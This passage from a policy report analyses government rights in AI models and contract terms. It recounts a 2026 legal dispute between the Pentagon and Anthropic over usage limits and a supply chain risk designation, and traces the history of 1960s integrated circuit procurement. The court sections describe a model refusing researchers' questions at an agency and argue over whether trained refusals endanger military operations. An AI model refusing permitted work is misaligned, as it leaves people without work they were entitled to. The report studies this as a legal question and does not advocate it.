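| Logs | Rights in its own prompts and answers, but not in the developer's monitoring records |
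| Updates | Notice before the developer retires a version, but no right to keep it |

An agency that has the weights on its own machines, as at Los Alamos, can decline to install an update. But it would not have the training data, and its licence might not allow it to change the weights or share them with another contractor.

Weights would also fit awkwardly into a custom defence contract, because it isn't obvious whether they are software or data. *Rights in Technical Data* (2025), the Pentagon's standard clause for non-commercial products, defines a computer database as data in a form that a computer can process, and excludes it from software. That definition seems to describe weights quite well, since they are numbers that do nothing until a program uses them. An agency with limited rights could probably use weights on any number of its own computers if they counted as technical data.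 If they were software instead, restricted rights would tie each copy to one computer at a time, which makes little sense for a model that needs many machines at once.

Government funding could further complicate rights in a model. Suppose the Pentagon paid a developer to train an existing model on military documents. Some training methods leave the original weights alone and store the changes in a small separate file. The government could claim unlimited rights in that file, but the file would be useless without the original model. Other methods change all the weights slightly, so nobody could separate the part that the government paid for. The government could then claim government-purpose rights in the whole model, and the developer would object. Both sides would be wise to agree on these rights before training starts.

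### Why patent law does not help much

The US government has two well-known powers over private inventions, but neither would easily get it a copy of a model.

Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, the government can use a patented invention, or have a contractor use it, without the owner's permission. The owner can sue the government for reasonable compensation but can't stop the use. Threatening to use this power can also help the government get a lower price. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut its price to the government from $1.77 to 95 cents a pill.

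A drug patent describes the drug, so other manufacturers can make it once the patent no longer blocks them. But § 1498, like the compulsory patent licences of 1954, doesn't force anyone to hand over secret weights. It would let the government use a patented training method, but the government would still have to find the data and pay for the computing. It also covers copyright, but that would only help a government that already had a copy of the weights. It is unclear whether copyright protects weights at all, since an automated process sets the numbers. If officials took the weights anyway, the developer could seek compensation under the takings law described earlier.

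March-in rights come from the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which lets companies and nonprofit contractors keep ownership of inventions they make with federal research money. The government can "march in" and require the owner of an invention to license it to other companies, for example if the owner is not trying to bring it to market or is failing to meet a health or safety need. No agency used this power in the Act's first four decades, and the National Institutes of Health rejected several requests to use it against high drug prices.

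The Act covers inventions conceived or first made to work under a federal funding agreement, and most frontier models were not developed under one. Even if federal money had paid for a model, the Act would cover only inventions that are or may be patentable, not every secret file the project produced. "Other transactions" also generally fall outside the Act, so the Pentagon's 2025 deals would not give the government march-in rights unless the parties had agreed to them.

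### Terms a government could negotiate

A government that wants more than the standard licence will therefore usually have to ask for it, and probably pay for it. These four terms would address the main kinds of dependence.

| Term | What the government would get | What it would cost the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow of weights | A copy to run if the developer fails or stops supplying the model | A custodian's fees, a new deposit for each version, and one more place where a thief could steal the weights |
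| Frozen version | The same model for an agreed period, such as three years | Chips and staff for an old model, including security fixes |
| Access for testing | A chance to test each version before adopting it | Computing, engineers' time, and the risk that testers leak weaknesses |
| Exit help | Prompts, logs and training examples in a usable format, and a few months of overlap with the next supplier | Some staff time, and a customer who can leave more easily |

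Under escrow, an independent custodian holds the weights and releases them only in specified circumstances, such as the developer's bankruptcy. US bankruptcy law gives many customers a right to keep using licensed technology if a bankrupt owner tries to drop the contract, but that right is little use to a customer without a copy. The custodian would also need the software that runs the model, and the government would need enough suitable chips. Someone should regularly start the model from the stored files to check that they work. A developer would probably accept release after a bankruptcy much more readily than release during a dispute over how the government may use the model.

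A frozen version could be fairly cheap for a large agency. If it needed 64 chips around the clock, the computing would cost about $1.1 million a year at the $2 per chip-hour used earlier for Apertus. A heavily used frontier model could need far more chips, and the developer might prefer to use them for newer products. A frozen model would also keep its mistakes, so the contract should allow security fixes but require the agency's consent for changes to the model's behaviour.

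Timing affects the price of data rights, and Pentagon specialists told GAO that programmes have the most leverage early on. In a survey of more than 200 programmes for weapons already in use, nearly half reported that the price proposed for data or software rights was not fair and reasonable. The Army did much better on a new gun system for the Stryker than on the basic vehicle. It got a complete set of technical data for the gun system because it told the competing companies that it would favour bids offering broader data rights.

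The government can still negotiate for technical data late in a program if it has something left to buy. When the Navy ordered its last F/A-18s, it negotiated a full set of technical data. It can share some of the data freely. For some of the rest, the Navy must offer certain work to the manufacturer first, and can go to another company if the manufacturer refuses.

An agency buying AI could copy the Army's method and ask each developer for separate prices on escrow, a frozen version, testing and exit help. It should not ask for everything, since GAO warns that excessive demands for data raise costs and can drive bidders away. AI developers can turn down a government contract more easily than Lockheed, which has few non-government customers for a stealth fighter. But an agency can replace a chatbot far more easily than an air force can replace its aircraft.

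For ordinary office work, exit help is probably the best value. An agency that keeps its own prompts, records and test questions can move to a better model when one appears, which would be more useful than having an escrowed copy of last year's model. A frozen or installed copy makes more sense for a weapons laboratory, which may need to repeat an old calculation exactly or keep working without a connection to the developer.

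## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to change the terms on which it used Anthropic's frontier model, and Anthropic refused. The dispute shows how much control over AI a government can gain as a customer, and what it can do to a supplier that refuses its terms.

### A contract with two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon also gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

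Anthropic's customers have to accept a usage policy. The Pentagon's version was looser than the ordinary one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

These limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. As Anthropic later stressed in court, it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or switch the model off. The Pentagon's version included a monitor that scored the risk of each request, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block requests.

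### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace the restrictions on Claude's use with a term letting the department and its contractors use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then made the demand a general policy. In a memo of 9 January 2026, he gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, notes that Hegseth also told officials to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military work. She thinks this instruction could cover a model's built-in refusals as well as its contract terms.

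Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it said AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic presumably knows Claude's reliability best, but its objection to surveillance is mostly about gaps in the law, where a software company has no special authority.

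### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

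Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept a defence order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. In 2020 Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators.

It is much less clear that the Act could have removed Anthropic's limits. Under the Commerce Department's rules for these orders, a supplier can refuse if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if it doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that the two limits were regular terms, since the Pentagon had bought Claude under them from the start. If the Pentagon had wanted a version retrained to refuse less, Anthropic could have said that it sold no such product. The government might have replied that a company can't use its own terms to avoid a law meant for national defence. No court had to decide, because Hegseth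 did not carry out this threat.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was ordering the supply chain risk designation and that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a cloud company with a Pentagon contract from renting Anthropic the computers it needs to run Claude.

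Civilian agencies obeyed within days. The Treasury and the State Department stopped using Claude, and the nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause work that used it. The General Services Administration removed Anthropic from its purchasing catalogue, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026).

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. His main evidence was a four-page memo dated three days after the public announcement and written by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

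### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Hegseth's post. It had negotiated the deal in a few days, and Sam Altman later admitted it was rushed. After a public backlash, he announced amendments on 2 March. One provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use the system.

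The table compares what Anthropic wanted with what OpenAI has disclosed. OpenAI has not published the full contract.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Two uses forbidden, even if lawful | Any lawful use |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Limits based on existing law and Pentagon policy |
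| Technical control | None once the model is installed | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own filters and cleared staff |

Tillipman argues that OpenAI's limits depend on how the Pentagon interprets the law, and that the word "intentionally" weakens the ban on surveillance. If an analyst asked a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and the answer included a detailed profile of an American, the Pentagon could say that nobody intended to watch that person.

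OpenAI may still have ended up with more practical control than Anthropic. Anthropic's terms were stricter, but it had no way to know if the Pentagon broke them, while OpenAI's filters could block a forbidden request as it arrived. Tillipman agrees that the filters may be OpenAI's best protection. But she asks which contract term would prevail if the filters blocked a lawful request. Hegseth's memo suggests he thinks the Pentagon should have the final say.

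Hegseth's requirement covers every Pentagon contract for AI services, so it also applies to Google and xAI. Altman told his staff that he expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to tell the Pentagon it would do whatever it was asked. If he is right, a developer can insist on limits only while its model is clearly better than those of competitors that don't require any. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, so developers may also face pressure from their own staff.

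### Two laws and two courts

A supply chain risk designation lets the government keep a supplier's products out of certain contracts, including when another contractor wants to use them. Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year Congress passed it | 2010 | 2018 |
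| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Who can use it here | The defence secretary, for national security systems | Executive agencies, for their contracts and subcontracts |
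| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

The courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called her decision a disgrace and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

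On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought one company's financial loss mattered less than keeping courts from managing how the Pentagon gets vital AI during a war. The United States was then fighting Iran. Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao issued the order (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026) and later decided the case.

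### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Lin concluded in August that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252. Congress had written the law to stop enemies from secretly tampering with military systems, and Anthropic had openly argued about a contract. Michael's memo claimed that the company could disable or alter Claude in wartime. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

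Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly train its own moral judgments into a future model. Lin found nothing to support this suspicion. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new version, and can test it first.

Hegseth had also skipped some required steps. Before using § 3252, he had to decide that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and tell Congress which ones he had considered. The six identical letters he sent to congressional committees discussed no alternatives.

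Lin also ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael had written that Anthropic's "risk level escalated" partly because it had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government said it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin didn't believe this, because the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

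She saw the threat to use the Defense Production Act as further evidence, since using it would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than dangerous to it. This point is weaker than it looks, because a department can depend on a supplier it distrusts. Distrust is harder to reconcile with Michael's friendly email of 4 March and the government's talks with Anthropic in April about using its new Mythos model for cybersecurity.

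The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute allowed it. Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. She rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

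Katsas and Rao upheld the designation under § 4713, and Henderson dissented. The majority held that § 4713, a 2018 law, is broader than § 3252 and doesn't require a hostile motive. It did not say that Lin had misread § 3252. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something for any reason. CCIA, a technology trade group, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

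On this reading, Anthropic's training methods could make the company a risk. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a model might unexpectedly refuse one in the middle of a Pentagon operation. This could happen even if Anthropic had no access to the installed model, because training would already have shaped the model's behaviour.

The majority also pointed to two incidents, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026; FASCSA is the 2018 law that contains § 4713). At one agency, Claude would not answer some of the researchers' questions. In the other incident, Anthropic had said a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms. The judges found it reasonable to fear that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths.

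Lin had interpreted the same incidents differently. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

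The general worry about refusals is still reasonable. The Pentagon tests Claude before installing it, but no tests can cover every request that soldiers might make. However, this is true of every frontier model. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse some requests, and it kept its filters in the Pentagon agreement. If such training were enough to create a supply chain risk, the Pentagon could exclude almost any AI developer and would need some other reason to choose between them.

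Henderson would have limited the law to deliberate subversion through deception. She wrote that it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She argued that the majority's definition makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

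Both sides can find some support in the wording. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests that the others don't require malice. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often read such a general phrase in light of the words before it. Because the case concerned national security, the majority gave the government the benefit of the doubt where the law was unclear, and that made a difference here.

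The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which it attributed to the failed contract talks. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's memo, which lists the company's behaviour in the press among its reasons. Still, the majority was judging a narrower measure than Lin. A refusal to accept contract terms could plausibly explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own supply chain, but not why it tried to stop thousands of companies from doing any business with Anthropic.

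Mondaq reports that the majority accepted that the Pentagon did not give the advance notice § 4713 requires, but treated this as a harmless error. Anthropic had a chance to respond afterwards and did not persuade the department. This is weak evidence that earlier notice would have made no difference, because Hegseth had already publicly called his decision final.

### Where the case stood in late November

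On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Foretek (2026), the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions.

Requests for a rehearing by the full court usually fail. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives this one a better chance than most, because of the dissent, the conflict with the California ruling and the importance of the issues. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, and points to three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are not much to base a forecast on, but the government's claim that little is at stake looks weak, because the ruling affects every technology company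 that attaches conditions to its sales to the Pentagon.

Until that changes, both rulings apply. Lin's order still blocks Trump's government-wide ban and the § 3252 designation, while the Pentagon can use § 4713 to keep Claude out of its own contracts. A defence contractor may generally still use Claude for unrelated work, such as its own payroll. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, which it must do before the exclusion can apply broadly.

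The designation could also affect allies. Rosen notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that Britain's defence ministry gets Anthropic's models mainly through the US software company Palantir, so a British official could lose access to a model because of a dispute over an American contract.

The damage to Anthropic seems to have been smaller than it feared. It told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers had raised concerns with it. But Lin blocked most of the measures within a month, and by November investors valued the company at well over $1 trillion. A smaller supplier might not have survived long enough to win in court.

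### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's best argument is that military decisions should stay under democratic control. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a programme's funding, but neither can replace the head of an AI company. A supplier also can't know the circumstances of most military operations. People who like Anthropic's two limits might still object if another company refused to let its model help defend Taiwan, or dropped its restrictions for one president and restored them for the next.

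Under "any lawful use", the Pentagon's own lawyers would usually decide what is lawful, often in secret, and the question might never reach a court. This weakens the argument that the term leaves the decision to elected officials in general. Congress is also elected, and it has not passed a law on most of the questions in this dispute.

Anthropic's limits also fell well short of a veto, because the company had no way to stop an operation. The Pentagon would mainly have risked a contract dispute by breaking them. Michael made the more serious allegation that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Nobody could sensibly run a missile defence that way. Lin described this as an offer to relax the policy when necessary, but a commander with only minutes to act would see little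 difference between the two.

A fixed limit that both sides accept in advance seems much easier to defend than case-by-case approval. The buyer knows what it can't use the system for and can plan around that, as an air force does with an aircraft that can't land on ships.

The argument for Anthropic is that companies often limit how customers use their products, and the government usually accepts a commercial supplier's standard terms. The maker of a model also knows how it fails. If Anthropic's tests show that Claude is unreliable at choosing targets, it would be odd to require the company to sell it for that purpose. The Pentagon can run its own tests, but it would be wise to take Anthropic's warning seriously.

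The case for a seller's limits is stronger where the law has gaps, because a company that refuses to help is not overruling Congress if Congress has never addressed the question. Rosen points out that the Pentagon's requirement to test autonomous weapons rigorously before using them is internal policy, not a statute, so the department can change it without Congress. On surveillance, American agencies can buy some personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. No agency used to have enough staff to sort through millions of people's records, but AI removes much of that obstacle.

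But a company's limit is a poor way to fill the gap. It covers one model, and the company can drop it under financial pressure. The Pentagon found another supplier within hours, and neither OpenAI's agreement nor the terms Anthropic wanted prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners.

### Why the Pentagon did not simply buy elsewhere

The Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic and moved to a supplier that accepted its terms. That would have respected both principles, since the government would have decided what it needed and the company would have decided what to sell. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Rosen also thinks the Pentagon could have ended the contract or invited new bids.

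One objection is that switching takes time. Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders had come to depend on it. According to the report, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. The Pentagon faces the same lock-in with the F-35, though six months is short compared with decades of aircraft repairs. Such dependence is a better reason to keep several suppliers than to punish one.

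The government's other objection was that ending one contract would not remove Claude from products that other contractors supplied. Lin noted that Michael's memo did not mention this problem, and that ordinary rules already restrict the use of banned subcontractors. Those rules exempt standard commercial products, however, and Claude might qualify. The Pentagon could instead have added a clause to the relevant contracts forbidding the use of Claude in particular systems. This would have taken more work than a designation, but would have solved the practical problem without calling an American company a threat to national security.

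Buying elsewhere therefore looks like the better choice on the public evidence. The exclusion under § 4713 at least relates to that goal. The attempted ban on all commercial activity went much further and is hard to see as anything but punishment.

A government that can exclude a supplier this way has more power than an ordinary customer, which can only buy from someone else. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company would become a supply chain risk if it threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills. Even if the Pentagon never went that far, a company negotiating with it now has to consider what might happen if it refuses. The government could gain control over how a model works without buying any shares, which is a fairly direct form of soft nationalisation.

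### Contracts as a substitute for legislation

Tillipman thinks how the United States sets rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons is a larger problem than whether the Pentagon or Silicon Valley should decide them. The country has been settling these questions through private agreements with individual companies, which she calls "regulation by contract". These agreements bind only the parties that sign them. The public often can't read them, and the parties can change them over a weekend, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did.

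Terms of use are also hard to enforce against a government. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and claim money later. The Pentagon's AI deals may instead be "other transactions", in which case the company has only the remedies it negotiated. By the time the company wins a dispute or ends the contract, the Pentagon may already have used the model for months in the way the company objected to. When a model reaches the military through another firm, as Claude did through Palantir, its developer may not be a party to the contract with the military.

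A statute would deal with several of these problems. If Congress wrote the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons into law, they would apply to every model, and a later defence secretary could not remove them with a memo. Lawmakers would also have to debate them publicly.

One reasonable reply to Tillipman is that Congress may not act, or may take years, while the Pentagon is already using these models in war, so an imperfect contract could be better than nothing in the meantime. Another is that contracts can be more precise than statutes. A developer that learns its model makes a particular error may change its terms a month later, whereas a statute with that level of detail would soon be out of date.

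Another reply is that statutes are also hard to enforce. The executive branch interprets surveillance law in secret too, and people who don't know that the government has watched them can't easily sue. A developer with security-cleared staff and its own filters might notice a violation that no court or journalist would. This is a good argument for OpenAI's arrangement, as long as the Pentagon allows the filters to remain. It is a much weaker argument for Anthropic's, which gave the company no way to see a violation.

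Tillipman seems right that contracts should not be the main protection against mass surveillance or unreliable autonomous weapons, but that doesn't mean developers should give up their limits before Congress acts. A law could set minimum restrictions for every supplier and still allow a company to sell a more restricted product, provided the government is free to buy a different one. To give companies a real choice, Congress would also need to narrow § 4713, because a company can't freely offer stricter terms if the Pentagon can treat the offer as a security risk.

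## Integrated circuits and public buyers in the 1960s

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms partly because most of its revenue came from other customers. The companies that made the first integrated circuits had almost no customers besides the US government, which bought 94% of their output in 1963. Its orders helped turn integrated circuits from an expensive novelty into an ordinary industrial part.

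An integrated circuit, or chip, is an electronic circuit made in one piece of material, usually silicon. Before chips, workers wired circuits together from separate transistors (electronic switches) and other parts, and every part and joint could fail. The number of active electronic parts in a bomber grew twelvefold between the B-17 and the B-58, according to *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, an Air Force Systems Command booklet from about 1965. Complicated equipment sometimes ran for only minutes between failures.

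### The first two large customers

Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated a working integrated circuit in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out a practical way to manufacture one the next year. Private buyers doubted that chips were worth the money. According to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), even IBM, the largest private customer of every major American semiconductor company, decided against using them in its new System/360 computers.

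NASA announced in 1962 that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo moon missions would use chips. MIT designed the computer and Raytheon built it. Each computer contained about 4,000 chips of a single simple type. The Computer History Museum's *1962* puts Apollo's total purchases at 200,000 chips, at $20 to $30 each. That comes to $4 million to $6 million, or about 5% of what the government spent on chips by the end of 1965. But much of Apollo's spending came when hardly anyone else was buying chips.

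The Air Force soon followed with the Minuteman II, a nuclear missile meant to fly farther than the first Minuteman without carrying a smaller payload. New engines would have been expensive, so Autonetics, the contractor for the guidance system, made the electronics lighter instead. In 1962 Texas Instruments won a contract to design custom chips for the missile. The museum's timeline lists 22 designs, while the Computer History Museum catalogue lists 13. By 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest buyer of integrated circuits.

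### The fall in prices

The economist John Tilton published the standard figures on government purchases in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), and Richard Levin used them in his 1982 history of the industry. The purchases include chips inside equipment that contractors built for the Pentagon, NASA and a few other agencies. The shares for 1962 to 1964 are Tilton's estimates.

| Year | Total US sales | Government purchases | Government share | Average price per chip |
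|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% | $2.33 |

Dividing sales revenue by average price suggests that companies sold about 80,000 chips in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Prices varied widely around the average. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reported that many early chips had cost more than $100, but that industrial customers could by then buy a simple memory circuit for a dollar.

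Tilton found that the cost of making early semiconductor devices fell by 20% to 30% each time the total number ever made doubled. The prices in the table fit this well, falling by about 23% per doubling between the end of 1962 and the end of 1968, while the total doubled between 11 and 12 times. Prices also reflect competition and changes in the mix of products, so this is only a rough check on costs.

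### What a guaranteed order paid for

Chips became cheaper with practice mainly because a smaller share of them were faulty. A manufacturer makes many chips at once on a thin slice of silicon called a wafer, and processing the wafer costs the same however many of them work. Suppose a wafer holds 100 chips and costs $200 to process. If 10 chips work, each working chip costs $20, but if engineers find the causes of the defects and 50 work, each costs $4. Engineers need to process many wafers to find those causes, and somebody has to buy the expensive chips in the meantime.

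The government paid high prices for the first units, which made it worthwhile for companies to enter the business. It also made progress payments before the work was finished. Its large orders gave companies enough production volume to learn from, and military users told suppliers in detail how their chips performed. Slomovic takes most of this explanation from Levin.

The prospect of these orders encouraged investment even before anyone had signed a contract. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery 2011) compares that prospect to a prize, since Texas Instruments spent its own money developing a product that the military would want. Purchases also helped new companies more than research contracts did. In 1959 new firms received 22% of federal research contracts for semiconductors but made 63% of all semiconductor sales.

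Military buyers wanted reliability even more than low weight. Tests of the Apollo chips indicated that a typical one would last more than 2,000 years, according to Air Force Systems Command. A computer with 4,000 such chips would still have a chip failure about every six months. A short test before shipping can't prove that a chip is this reliable, so the factory has to run large numbers of chips for a long time, trace each failure to its cause and change the manufacturing process. The improved process then benefits every customer.

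Something similar had already happened with transistors. Fairchild supplied them for the Minuteman I missile, and some failed when loose specks of metal inside the case touched exposed silicon. Jean Hoerni, one of the company's founders, developed the planar process, which leaves a protective layer of oxide over the sensitive areas. The process made transistors more reliable, and Noyce's integrated circuit also used it. Texas Instruments later sold nearly the same logic chips in a military version, the 5400 series, and a cheaper commercial version, the 7400 series.

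The military also insisted on a second source, meaning another American company that could make an interchangeable chip, because one supplier's production problems could otherwise delay a whole missile. To comply, companies exchanged designs and enough knowledge of their manufacturing methods to produce identical parts. This gave the Pentagon a realistic alternative to the original supplier early on, which it failed to get for the F-35. By 1964 Texas Instruments and Fairchild together held half the chip market, Motorola and Westinghouse had nearly 20%, and about twenty other firms competed for the rest.

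### How the government lost its influence

Government spending on chips doubled between 1965 and 1968, but the government's share of sales fell by almost half because other customers' purchases grew much faster. Zenith had put a chip in a small hearing aid, and computer makers soon became the largest group of private buyers. By 1978 the government bought 10% of the chips sold in the United States, computer makers and industrial firms each bought 37.5%, and makers of consumer goods bought the remaining 15%.

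Commercial customers also began to decide what companies invented. Intel's first microprocessor, which put a computer's central processor on one chip, began as an order from a Japanese calculator company and came out in 1971. The military became a less attractive customer. It wanted chips that could survive extreme temperatures and radiation, expected suppliers to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon remained in service, and placed orders that were hard to predict. By the 1970s military chips often lagged behind commercial ones in performance.

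In 1980 the Pentagon tried to catch up through a research programme called Very High Speed Integrated Circuits. It planned to spend a little over $200 million in six years but spent nearly $900 million in ten. Mowery concludes that the programme failed to meet its objectives, and that the government had little influence over an industry that by then served mostly commercial customers. The programme's spending averaged about $90 million a year, while American chip sales had already passed $2 billion a year in 1978.

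Other assessments have been slightly more favourable. Slomovic, writing while the programme was still running, found that it had met its first-phase goals but had trouble getting the new chips into weapons. The Potomac Institute, in *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025), agrees that it produced no major advances but thinks it encouraged chipmakers to do more long-term research. That would be a modest return on $900 million, and it is hard to know how much of this research the chipmakers would have done anyway.

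The Pentagon also made it harder for companies to use the results. It restricted exports and publication to keep the Soviet Union from copying the chips, and it could classify the technology. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices cited the possible restrictions as a reason to stay out. The restrictions made sense for national security, but they discouraged the companies most able to spread the technology.

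### NASA's payments for cargo spacecraft

In 2006 NASA started the Commercial Orbital Transportation Services programme, which paid companies to develop rockets and capsules that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. The programme used a different kind of contract from the traditional "cost-plus" contract. Under a cost-plus contract, the government covers the company's costs, as it does at the national laboratories, so taxpayers bear most of the cost of delays.

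NASA agreed a fixed payment for each milestone, such as a design review, an engine test or a flight. A company that missed a milestone didn't get the payment, and one that overspent had to cover the extra cost itself. The companies also had to raise private money, but they owned what they built and could sell it to other customers.

SpaceX received $396 million and Orbital Sciences $288 million, and private funds covered more than half the development cost. SpaceX's Dragon capsule reached the station in 2012 and Orbital's Cygnus in 2013. A third company, Rocketplane Kistler, could not raise enough private money. NASA ended the company's agreement in 2007 after paying it about $32 million, and used the unspent money to bring in Orbital.

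NASA estimated in 2011 that SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would have cost about $4 billion to develop under a traditional approach, or $1.7 billion under a more commercial one. SpaceX reported spending about $390 million on Falcon 9 and a smaller earlier rocket, and NASA checked the figure. The saving is probably real, but nobody knows its exact size. NASA's estimate came from a statistical model based on its own past projects, and even the commercial estimate was more than four times what SpaceX reported spending on both rockets. The comparison also leaves out the Dragon capsule.

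Milestone payments would not have been enough by themselves. In December 2008, NASA ordered 20 deliveries from SpaceX and Orbital for a total of $3.5 billion, before either company had flown a cargo mission. Like the chipmakers, they could invest knowing they had a customer. Both companies gave NASA a way to reach the space station, but only SpaceX's Falcon 9 changed the wider market. It went on to launch satellites for many private companies, whereas Orbital's Antares rocket found almost no customers besides NASA.

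### Would companies have developed chips anyway?

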